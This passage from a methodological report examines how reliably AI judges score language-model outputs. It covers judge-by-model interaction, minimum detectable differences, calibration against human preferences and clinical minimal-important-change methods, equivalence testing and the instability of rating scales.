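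A judge should pass such a test, but passing proves little, because a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass perfectly. Usami and colleagues found that under stricter instructions, Qwen2.5-32B still made no errors on copies, but it chose the benchmark's preferred answer from a genuine pair only 59% of the time, down from 82%, mainly because it declared more ties. Tests with copies also can't detect judge-by-model interaction, because a judge that is biased against a model is equally biased against its copy, and the bias cancels.

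### Forty-two systems and nine judges

Measuring the interaction takes several judges and many models. Anand used 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges each scored the answers three times, from 0 to 5, under one general rubric. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a set of 805 instructions) and a set Anand selected because models' scores on it differed widely.

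The table gives the minimum detectable difference for one judge, one run and 30 prompts. It also gives the reliability that a single judge's scores would approach as the number of prompts grows, which is σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)).

| Prompts | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) | Reliability ceiling, nine judges | Reliability ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|
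| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Selected set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 |

On AlpacaEval 2, going from 30 prompts to all 805 lowered the minimum detectable difference only from 0.58 to 0.41, and no number of prompts would take it below about 0.40. A confidence interval computed by resampling only the prompts would have been too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

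The nine judges included an intentionally weak model, an older model of the kind that past papers used, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Few developers would choose such a panel, so Anand treats the results from the six current models as the main ones. If judges resemble those six, a single judge can reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 on three of the four sets of prompts. A single judge still can't reach it on MT-Bench, where 30 prompts require five judges, compared with 25 if the judges resemble the panel of nine.

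The duplicate judge and its original disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did, so calling one model through several providers is a poor substitute for a panel of different models. Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls on MT-Bench. The best split was 30 prompts and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls. The best split never had a judge grade the same answer twice.

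Anand then compared these limits with the gains that papers report. Sixty published improvements could be converted to a 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points, less than half the smallest value in the table. The 17 of these on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points, and all fell below the benchmark's minimum detectable difference. Even when a judge grades all 80 questions, that minimum is 0.54 points, or almost a full point on MT-Bench's own 1–10 scale.

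These 17 gains may still be real, but one judge and one run could not have confirmed them under Anand's conditions. Those conditions also made detection difficult, because the limits come from the panel of nine and from systems ranging from 2024 models to the current best, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Anand found less judge-by-model interaction with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, and far less in pairwise comparisons. The evidence is weaker still for the other 43 gains, because most came from tests that Anand never measured.

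Readers can rarely check, because papers leave out the information they would need. Anand assembled 628 papers, sampled 320 and identified 227 that compared systems using a judge. (The caption of the results table gives 92, but the text gives 227 throughout.) About 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 39% specified the judge's version and 20% stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported some measure of uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers. A person who coded 30 of them without seeing the automated results found that 17% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, close to the 20% in the automated results.

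Human graders have the same problem, often to a greater degree. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, Anand divided the variance from rater-by-system interaction by the variance between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Replacing the AI judge with a single human expert would therefore make small differences harder to detect.

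### Errors in a score reported alone

Some larger estimates of judge error concern a different quantity, the error in one model's absolute score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors for a safety test and a test of political ideology, with and without error from the judge and the wording of its instructions. The usual standard errors, which leave this error out, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as they implied.

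The safety test was AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit organisation MLCommons. Four models answered 36 of its prompts, and three judges decided whether each of 141 answers was safe. The variance of the average score had these main sources:

- 43.8% from how lenient each judge was overall
- 20.8% from differences between answers in the same hazard category
- 16.7% from judges disagreeing about particular answers
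- 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions

Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Messing also shows how more data can make an interval less trustworthy. One simulation used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and the target was the average result over three judges and five wordings. An ordinary interval from one judge and one wording contained that target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around that one judge's own answer.

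Much of this error cancels when one judge grades two models under the same instructions. The judge's leniency and its reaction to the wording, which make up 56% of the variance in the AILuminate example, affect both models equally. An unknown part of the 16.7% from disagreements about particular answers also cancels. Messing counted each prompt and its answer as one item, so this share combines judges' opinions of the prompt, which cancel, with their opinions of the model, which don't. Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the judge-by-model interaction.

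The warning therefore applies in full to a safety rate considered on its own, such as one that a regulator compares with a pass mark. When the same judge scores two versions of a model, a correction of 53% to 70% would probably be too large.

### Why reliability is a poor summary of a judge

An obvious response is to measure a judge's reliability once and use only judges that score well. Choi and colleagues propose something similar. They have a judge score the same answers under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. An item response model, a statistical model from educational testing, then estimates the quality of each answer from its four scores. Reliability is again the share of the total variance that is real, calculated from these estimates and their errors.

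Seven judges graded the helpfulness of the same answers, and their reliabilities ranged from 0.64 to 0.86. GPT-4o reached 0.84, while GPT-4o mini and two Llama 4 models fell below the 0.7 that Choi and colleagues require. Because all seven graded the same answers, these differences are at least partly due to the judges.

The cut-off is harder to defend. GPT-4o's reliability ranged from 0.48 for whether chat replies were understandable to 0.96 for one measure of image quality. None of the seven judges exceeded 0.53 on understandability, probably because most of the replies were understandable, which left little real variation to detect.

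Zhu's judge and an error-free answer key had almost the same reliability coefficient, 0.522 and 0.523, because reliability depends partly on the answers being graded. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate and a judge with a 20% error rate also had nearly the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, when the second graded a more varied set of answers. Systematic mistakes can even raise reliability. The real judge's errors clustered on certain questions and answers, which made its coefficient higher than the 0.470 it would have averaged if the errors had fallen at random. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself requires either correct answers to check the judge against or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

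Anand's design varies the judge, but a ceiling of 0.600 or 0.798 still depends on which systems the judges compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 2.8% of MT-Bench's score variance, down from 4.5%.

Reliability is most misleading for differences, which are exactly what a developer wants to measure. Take two sets of scores with the same SD and the same reliability r, and let c be the correlation between them. If their errors are independent, then

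variance of the difference = 2 × SD² × (1 − c)

error variance of the difference = 2 × SD² × (1 − r)

reliability of the difference = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 − c) = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.84 and their correlation is 0.70, the reliability of their difference is (0.84 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.47. More than half of the variance in the difference is therefore error, even though both scores seem reliable on their own.

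An evaluation with less reliable score differences may still be the better one, because it can estimate the average change more precisely. In the worked example, the two versions' scores have a correlation of about 0.43, and the differences have a reliability of 0.72. If the versions had been more alike, with a correlation of 0.70, the reliability would fall to 0.47, but the SD of the differences would also fall, from 1.6 to 1.16. The confidence interval for the average change would narrow from ±0.16 points to ±0.11. The judge's error on a single answer would be 0.6 points in both cases, so the reliability would fall only because there is less real variation between the two versions.

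It is therefore better to report error in scale points, which is also easier to estimate. Anand could estimate the minimum detectable differences to within about 7%, while the variance between systems, which every reliability coefficient depends on, was uncertain by more than 100%. However, errors in scale points aren't comparable between tests. Anand's selected prompts have the largest minimum detectable difference in the table, but the systems' averages spanned 2.63 points on them, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to that spread, the selected prompts separate systems better than MT-Bench does.

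### Adding the judge to the worked example

The developer's 400 prompts gave a standard error of 0.08 for each change, or a variance of 0.0064. This variance already includes the judge's repeat noise. To include the judge-by-model interaction, the developer has to estimate its size, which requires at least two judges to score both versions.

Suppose earlier tests with several judges gave an interaction SD of 0.15 points for each version. Published figures are higher. The five gaps between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have an SD of 0.39, which implies 0.39 / √2, or about 0.27 points, for each model. Anand's results for AlpacaEval 2 imply about 0.26 after conversion to a scale of 1 to 10. A lower value is a reasonable guess for two versions of one model until someone measures it.

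Each version has its own interaction with the judge, so the variance of the difference between versions rises by 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 with one judge and by 0.009 with five.

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from judges | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 400 prompts | 0.0064 | 0.0450 | 0.44 |
| 1 judge, 2,500 prompts | 0.0010 | 0.0450 | 0.42 |
| 5 judges, 400 prompts | 0.0064 | 0.0090 | 0.24 |
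| 5 judges, 2,500 prompts | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.20 |

With one judge, the harmlessness gain of 0.20 is less than half the smallest gain the developer could detect. Its interval widens from (+0.04, +0.36) to (−0.24, +0.64), so the gain is no longer significant. Another 2,100 prompts would make almost no difference. Using five judges lowers the detection threshold to 0.24 and makes adding prompts useful again. With five judges and 2,500 prompts, the threshold is 0.196, which the gain of 0.20 would just exceed. The helpfulness loss of 0.10 is too small to detect under any of these designs.

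An evaluation can use five judges without making more judge calls than it would with one. *CyclicJudge* proposes rotating them, so that each judge grades both versions' answers to 80 of the 400 prompts. The threshold is then the 0.24 in the table. Having all five judges grade every answer would also average out some repeat noise, but it would lower the threshold only to 0.23. In a test with five judge calls per MT-Bench question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations, and rotation reduced this to 20%.

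These thresholds are valid only if the developer knows the interaction SD. If the developer estimates it from only five judges, the estimate is rough and 1.96 is too small a multiplier.

A panel also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every judge penalised opening warnings, adding judges would only make the developer more certain that helpfulness had fallen. On SummEval, Anand increased reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 by using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and ten articles. But the correlation between the judges' ranking of the systems and the human experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified the experts' top three systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

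## The view that a change matters only against an outside criterion

Even if the developer collects enough judges and prompts to be sure that helpfulness fell by a tenth of a point, they still don't know whether anyone would mind. Many clinical researchers hold that only an outside criterion can settle this, not further analysis of the scores. In their view, a change matters only if it is at least as large as the smallest important difference that the criterion implies.

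### Thresholds taken from the spread of the scores

Outside evidence is hard to collect, so researchers have tried to set a threshold from the scores alone, using what clinicians call distribution-based methods. The best known sets the smallest important difference at half a standard deviation. It comes from a 2003 review in which Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich found that nearly all the published thresholds in 38 studies of health questionnaires were close to that value. Wyrwich and colleagues had already suggested one standard error of measurement as the threshold in 1999.

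The judge in the worked example has an SD of 1.5 and a standard error of measurement of 0.6, so the two rules give thresholds of 0.75 and 0.6 points. The thresholds would be equal if the judge's reliability were 0.75, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Both of the developer's changes are too small to count under either rule.

The half-SD rule has some evidence behind it. De Vet and colleagues report that the pattern held for general and disease-specific questionnaires, whatever the number of answer options. Norman and colleagues explained it with research on perception, in which the limit of people's ability to tell things apart is about one part in seven, or close to half an SD.

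De Vet and colleagues use that explanation as an objection, because a limit on what people can tell apart is a threshold for detecting a change, and people can detect changes they don't care about. The standard error of measurement has the same weakness, because it describes only the instrument's error.

Comparisons with patients' own reports support the objection. Researchers studying asthma, heart failure and chronic lung disease counted patients as improved if they felt a little or somewhat better, and found a threshold close to one standard error of measurement. Researchers studying back, neck and leg problems required a larger improvement and found a threshold of 2.3 to 2.6 standard errors. The two groups of studies also used different statistical methods, so the definition of improvement probably explains only part of the gap.

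With an AI judge, the thresholds from both rules would also shift for reasons that don't affect which changes users care about. Adding some very easy and very hard prompts might raise the SD from 1.5 to 2.0, and so the half-SD threshold from 0.75 to 1.0. Averaging four independent grades of each answer would halve the standard error of measurement, from 0.6 to 0.3, and lower the threshold based on it.

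### How a criterion sets a threshold

In criterion-based methods, which clinicians call anchor-based, patients fill in a questionnaire before and after treatment, then rate how much they have changed on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". *Minimal important change (MIC)* (Terwee, Peipert and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to turn these answers into a threshold.

In the simplest method, called the mean change method, researchers average the score changes of patients who said they were "a little better." This group is often small, which makes the average imprecise. The average is also too high to be a minimum, because some patients reported an improvement even though their scores changed by less than the average.

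The ROC method (for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection) uses all the patients. Researchers divide them into improved and not improved, then test every possible cut-off on the questionnaire to see how well it separates the two groups. The threshold is the cut-off with the smallest sum of the two error rates. In this invented example, it is 8 points:

| Cut-off | Improved patients missed | Other patients wrongly counted as improved | Sum |
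|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 points | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 12 points | 45% | 5% | 50% |

Predictive modelling replaces the search with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a patient belongs to the improved group from the change in that patient's score:

ln(odds of improvement) = C + B × change in score

The threshold is the change at which the score leaves the odds where they stood before anyone looked at it. If p is the share of all patients who improved, those starting odds are p / (1 − p), and

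threshold = (ln(starting odds) − C) / B

Suppose 60% of patients improved, so the starting odds are 1.5, and the regression gives C = −1.2 and B = 0.2. The threshold is (ln 1.5 + 1.2) / 0.2, or about 8 points. A patient who gained more than that is more likely to have improved than the average patient in the study.

Both the ROC method and predictive modelling are biased unless about half the patients improved. Predictive modelling has a published correction, and Terwee and colleagues recommend the corrected version over the other methods. Few researchers had adopted it by 2021. Of 28 criterion-based studies of PROMIS, a widely used family of health questionnaires, 24 used some form of mean change, five used a ROC curve and one used predictive modelling.

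The criterion can also be an event. *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke* used whether patients went home from hospital. Researchers can also show people written descriptions of two states of health and ask whether moving from one to the other would be an important change. This method comes closest to what an AI developer can do, since a user can read the old and new answers to a prompt side by side.

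### Why published thresholds disagree

These methods can give different thresholds for the same patients. *Minimal clinically important difference of commonly used patient-reported outcome measures* (Maredupaka, Meshram and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies of knee replacement. One of these calculated three thresholds for the Oxford Knee Score, which runs from 0 to 48. Mean change gave 9 points and the ROC method gave 7. Subtracting the average change of patients who felt about the same from that of patients who felt a little better gave 5. Across all the studies, the threshold for this score ranged from 4.7 to 10 points. For general health on another questionnaire, one study calculated a threshold of −7.3, which means patients who called themselves somewhat better had scored worse after surgery.

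Some of the variation comes from how much improvement researchers require. Terwee and colleagues count "a little better" as improved. *Minimal important change of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score* counts only "much better" and "completely recovered", on the grounds that a slight improvement might not matter clinically. Researchers can't use statistics to choose between these definitions.

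Changes in the criterion also have to correlate with changes in the score. Terwee and colleagues require a correlation of at least 0.30 between the change in score and the patient's answer, while *Clinical cut-offs for hip- and knee arthroplasty outcome* lists other recommendations of 0.40 to 0.70, or above 0.50. This correlation between changes can be far lower than the correlation between levels. In *Establishing clinically meaningful within-individual improvement thresholds for eight patient-reported outcome measures*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, most criteria correlated above 0.7 with the scores at the start, but the correlations between changes a year later were generally below 0.3.

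An AI judge could easily show the same pattern. It might rank twenty very different models as people do and still be a poor guide to whether the latest version of one model had improved. A developer who reports only that the rankings agree has not validated the score for small changes.

Researchers often don't report the correlation with the outside criterion. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs)* reviewed thresholds for scores that doctors assign to patients with skin disease. These scores resemble those from AI judges in that somebody else does the rating. For 17 of the 29 thresholds, the original studies mentioned no correlation with the criterion. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, on urinary incontinence, rated all 78 criterion-based thresholds it examined as low in credibility.

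Memory is another source of error. Patients who report how much they have changed must recall how they felt months earlier, and Maredupaka and colleagues note that patients' present condition affects their answers. A survey asking whether a chatbot has improved since spring would have the same problem, but comparing two responses side by side mostly avoids it.

Thresholds also vary with the population and the direction of change. De Vet and colleagues cite studies in which people with severe back pain needed to gain more points than people with mild pain to consider the change important. Cancer patients who felt worse had much larger changes in score than those who felt better by a comparable amount. A threshold for gains in helpfulness may therefore be wrong for losses, and one derived from programmers may be wrong for people asking about their medication.

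Different parties could also reasonably choose different thresholds for a change that matters, because they want different things. Rai, Yazdany and colleagues (2015), in *Approaches for estimating minimal clinically important differences in systemic lupus erythematosus*, point out that a patient may want fewer symptoms, society may want the patient back at work, and an insurer may want to close the claim.

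### Score gaps and human judgement in machine translation

Machine translation is a large example of calibrating automatic text scores against human judgment. For years, researchers relied on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and they had a sense of how much a one-point difference mattered. Newer metrics use neural networks and have very different ranges, so that experience no longer helped researchers interpret score differences.

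Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, worked out what a score gap meant for ten metrics, using 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had also rated. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and counted how often the metric and the human ratings favoured the same system. They then fitted a curve to the results:

agreement = a / (1 + e^(−b × gap))

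Here a is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and b determines how quickly agreement rises with the gap. The fitted curves gave these gaps for BLEU and for CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no human translation to compare with:

| Agreement with people | BLEU gap | CometKiwi gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

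When Kocmi and colleagues added sentences to the test, the gap between two systems stayed roughly constant but the p-value kept falling. The thresholds transferred only partly to other data. On 1,414 pairs from public competitions, one metric agreed with people more often than its curve predicted, and another much less often. The relationship between the systems mattered even more. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched human ratings about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. A developer comparing two versions of one model therefore shouldn't use a threshold from a leaderboard of unrelated models.

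These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Kocmi and colleagues left out metrics based on large language models and almost none of the translation systems used a large language model. People could also agree nine times in ten that one system is better and still consider the improvement trivial, so in de Vet and colleagues' terms the figures are closer to thresholds for detection by people.

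More recent evidence suggests that a calibration can expire when models improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a set of real freelance projects in which human evaluators decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Its researchers also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the combined human acceptance rate of 3.3% for four earlier models. On two newer models the judge was far too generous:

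| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it put Opus 4.8 about 15 percentage points ahead of the earlier models, while people put it only 5 points ahead. Treating the judge's score gaps as gaps in human acceptance would have overstated the progress threefold.

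### Possible criteria for helpfulness and harmlessness

For helpfulness, the most direct criterion is blind user preference, in which people choose between answers from the two versions without knowing which is which. The results arrive quickly and apply to the exact versions being tested. However, a user may prefer a confident, pleasant answer that turns out to be wrong, and many users can't check the answer to a technical question.

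Measuring task completion, such as whether the user's code ran or a client would have accepted the work, avoids some of this. Continued use, such as how many people return the next month, reflects what users do rather than what they say, but price, habit and rival products also affect it. Rai and colleagues observe that few clinical studies have used objective criteria because acceptable ones are scarce, and AI developers may well have the same difficulty.

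Different criteria can lead to very different conclusions about the same models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of benchmark results. The index is not a judged helpfulness score, so we can infer little from this result about any particular judge, but it shows that a model can lead on a general measure and still fall short on the work an employer wants done.

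*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on a checklist of what Epoch expects from its staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Whether that score is good enough depends on what an employer needs. One who uses AI for first drafts might still find such a model valuable, but one who wants finished work without supervision could use neither model.

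Users are less suitable judges of harmlessness, because someone who asks for help with a fraud may be pleased with the answer, and their rating leaves out the victim's view. Rai and colleagues report a suggestion that patients should judge changes in quality of life but that doctors may be better judges of disease activity. By the same reasoning, specialists could rate how much damage an answer might do, so that a recipe for a nerve agent counts for more than a rude joke.

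The share of answers that violate a written policy is easier to count, but it treats all violations alike. Violations are also rare in good models. At a rate of 1%, 400 prompts would produce about four, too few for calibration. If another AI model identifies the violations using much the same rubric, it may make the same mistakes as the judge, so the criterion is no longer really an outside one.

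### Testing whether a change is too small to matter

Once the developer has a threshold, they can test whether a change is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test can't show this, since a small evaluation may miss a real change. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the developer can treat the change as negligible only if the data rule that out.

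The developer first sets an equivalence margin, which is a difference below which the two versions count as equal for practical purposes. With a margin of 0.4 points, there are two possibilities to reject:

- the new version is worse by 0.4 points or more
- the new version is better by 0.4 points or more

Each hypothesis gets its own one-sided test, usually at the 5% level. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.4 and +0.4. Using the 95% interval, as in the rest of the worked example, is slightly stricter. A developer worried only about a loss needs only the first test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

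A change can be statistically significant and also pass an equivalence test. With 2,500 prompts and one judge, the interval for the change in helpfulness is −0.16 to −0.04, which excludes zero but lies well inside a margin of ±0.4. This interval doesn't account for the judge's own error. If an interval crosses −0.4 or +0.4, the result is undecided and the developer needs more data.

Bayesian statisticians use a region of practical equivalence for the same purpose. They calculate a probability distribution for the true difference and see how much of it falls inside the region. This gives a probability, such as a 95% chance that the difference is too small to matter, which can be easier to act on than a pass-or-fail result.

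Both methods depend on the developer choosing the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

### The helpfulness loss in the worked example

Suppose the developer has many earlier pairs of versions of the same model, with known gaps in judged helpfulness. People compare their answers blind, and the share who prefer the higher-scoring version fits a simple curve:

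share preferring the higher-scoring version = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × gap))

In this invented example, calibration against people's preferences equates a gap of 0.4 points with a 55% preference for the higher-scoring version, and a gap of 0.1 with about 51%. Before seeing the new scores, the developer decides to delay a release if at least 55% of people would prefer the old version. The smallest important loss is therefore 0.4 points. The developer chose the 55% threshold by deciding how much dissatisfaction to accept, and the calibration converted it to points.

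The helpfulness score fell by 0.10. The table uses the standard errors from the 400-prompt designs, which are 0.227 points with one judge and 0.124 with five. The last column assumes no prior opinion about the size of the change.

| Design | 95% interval | Rules out a loss of 0.4? | Chance that the change is within ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | −0.54 to +0.34 | No | 89% |
| Five judges | −0.34 to +0.14 | Yes | 99% |

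With one judge, the developer can't rule out a drop in helpfulness large enough to delay the release. Five judges are enough to rule that out, but not to tell whether helpfulness fell at all.

The single-judge design was unlikely from the start to show equivalence. Even if two versions are exactly equal, a standard equivalence test has an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than the margin only when the margin is at least about 2.9 standard errors, which is 0.66 points with one judge and 0.36 with five.

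The five-judge result could also change because the threshold is itself estimated with error. Terwee and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for it. If the true threshold were 0.3 points instead of 0.4, the interval of −0.34 to +0.14 would no longer rule out an important loss.

Small losses can also accumulate. If five successive releases each lose 0.1 points, every loss is within the margin, but the fifth release is half a point worse than the version before the first. Comparing each release with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

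For a single important release, the developer could skip the conversion and ask people directly. Detecting a 55% preference with 80% power takes about 800 independent comparisons, which many companies could afford, but detecting a 51% preference takes about 20,000. Calibrated scores are more useful during training, when there may be dozens of versions to compare and no time to recruit people for each.

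The harmlessness gain of 0.20 needs its own calibration against expert severity ratings or policy violations. The preference curve can't provide that calibration, because a point on one rubric may not be worth the same as a point on another.

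## The view that rating scales are too unstable for small differences

A calibration of score differences against human preferences stays accurate only if a point represents the same difference in quality across the scale and from month to month. Critics of rating scales think this condition usually fails. In their view, a judge's 8 has no fixed meaning, so nobody should read anything into a tenth of a point, and developers should instead ask judges which of two answers is better.

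### What an 8 stands for

A rating scale gets its meaning from its anchors, the descriptions of what each score stands for. OpenAI's helpfulness rubric describes all four of its scores, but many prompts describe almost none. One in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists four qualities, including helpfulness and clarity, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 without describing any of the scores. A prompt in *Who Drifted* (2026) only labels 0 as worst and 4 as best, so the judge has to decide how good an answer must be to earn a 3.

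*Who Drifted* also includes a harsher prompt for the same judge and scale, meant to imitate an unannounced change in scoring policy. It instructs the judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to pick the lower score when unsure between two. Results from both prompts would appear in a table as scores out of 4, and a reader couldn't tell them apart.

Even when every score has a description, the steps between scores may not be equal, but each one-point change has the same effect on an average. Suppose safety training lowers the scores of 40 of the 400 answers in the worked example by one point each. Average helpfulness falls by 0.10 whether those answers dropped from 9 to 8 or from 3 to 2. On OpenAI's rubric, the step from 1 to 2 separates a flat refusal from a refusal that teaches the user something, and the step from 3 to 4 separates a partial answer from a full one. Users may well care more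 about one of these steps than the other.

Educational testing has a way to express uneven steps. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. If P(c) is the probability that a judge gives the score c, the model is

ln(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − judge severity − dimension severity − threshold between c and c + 1

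Dimension severity reflects that some dimensions, such as coherence, are harder to score well on than others. Each step up the scale has its own threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1.0 between 7 and 8, 3.0 between 8 and 9, and 3.5 between 9 and 10, and that both severities are zero. An 8 is then the most likely score for an answer with a quality between 1.0 and 3.0, and a 9 only between 3.0 and 3.5. One answer could improve by almost two units and still get an 8, while another could improve by 0.6 units, from 2.95 to 3.55, and go from an 8 to a 10.

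The model can correct for uneven steps, but only under the assumption that every judge on a panel spaces the scale the same way. The correction also doesn't make judges agree with people. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to human raters and to 17 small open-weight judges, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With only expert raters and the larger judges, the rank correlation was 0.69.

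### Bunching near the top

AI judges tend to give high scores. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, four judges gave 171,155 ratings from 1 to 5, of which 57.5% were 5s and 89.3% were 4 or higher. An answer that already has a 5 can't score higher if it improves, so averages near the top understate the differences between good models.

Generous scoring also produces ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs in which one answer was known to be preferred, so ties were mistakes, unlike those in Tripathi and colleagues' test. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9% of the time.

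Judges can also compress the whole scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each one-point rise in the human label. Noise in the human labels explains some of this, but the scores of a judge no noisier than a single human rater would still have risen by more than 0.50. Compression weakens the case for dismissing small changes, because a change of a tenth of a point from such a judge may reflect a larger difference in quality.

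How much judges bunch their scores depends on the judge and the material. On research-level maths, the Qwen judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) gave scores close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS judges used most of the range. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found bunched scores when judges graded reference translations and summaries. Every judge in a follow-up test gave lower and more varied scores to the output of real systems, so much of the bunching in the original test came from giving the judges only good answers.

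Bunched scores can still separate models. In *ConVAWG*, 50.7% of the best system's dialogues earned a 5 for seeming human, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.2 and 27.1% for DeepSeek-V4. A developer whose averages are all close to the maximum can learn more from the share of answers at each score.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

If the choice of scale didn't affect an AI judge's ratings, an answer that got a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 would get a 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, since both are the midpoint. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with ten recent reasoning models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative they were) and about 500 for toxicity. Each model used three prompts of increasing detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which makes 120 judge designs per task.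 Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the scores to the 1–7 scale and defined a design's bias as the difference between its average score and the human raters' average.

Changing only the rating scale moved the bias in the toxicity task by up to 0.93 points, which is 15.5% of the scale, or equivalent to 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the effect came from the scale with a zero in the middle. Judges using it overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, the choice of scale moved toxicity bias by only 0.07 points on average.

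Across both tasks, the designs' averages were 0.11 points away from the human averages, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff reasonably conclude that most designs are good enough for measuring sentiment or toxicity. The result may be less reassuring for differences of a tenth of a point, since 0.11 points here corresponds to about 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 10, more than the helpfulness loss in the worked example. But the gap between a judge's scores and human scores isn't the error in a comparison between two models, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. The finding is mainly a reason not to compare an 8.1 from one study with an 8.0 from another.

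The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did slightly better than the coarser ones. Their average bias was 0.08 points instead of 0.15, and their average error on a single sentence was 0.44 instead of 0.55. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It compared six judges with twelve graduate students, and agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale.

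| | Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 500 sentences for each of two tasks | 150 items from six benchmarks |
| Scales | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 |
| Fractions | Prompt examples use them only on 0–1 | Allowed on every scale |
| Human ratings | On the 1–7 scale only | Repeated on every scale |
| Best result | 0–1 and 0–100 | 0–5 |

Much of the conflict probably comes from how the studies treated fractions. A judge in Li and colleagues' study could answer 4.3 on the 0–5 scale, so that scale was not really coarse, and the study measured the effect of the range rather than the number of steps. On Vaugrante and Hagendorff's coarser scales, judges mostly had seven whole numbers to choose from. Half of those coarse designs also used the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, which exaggerates the advantage of finer scales.

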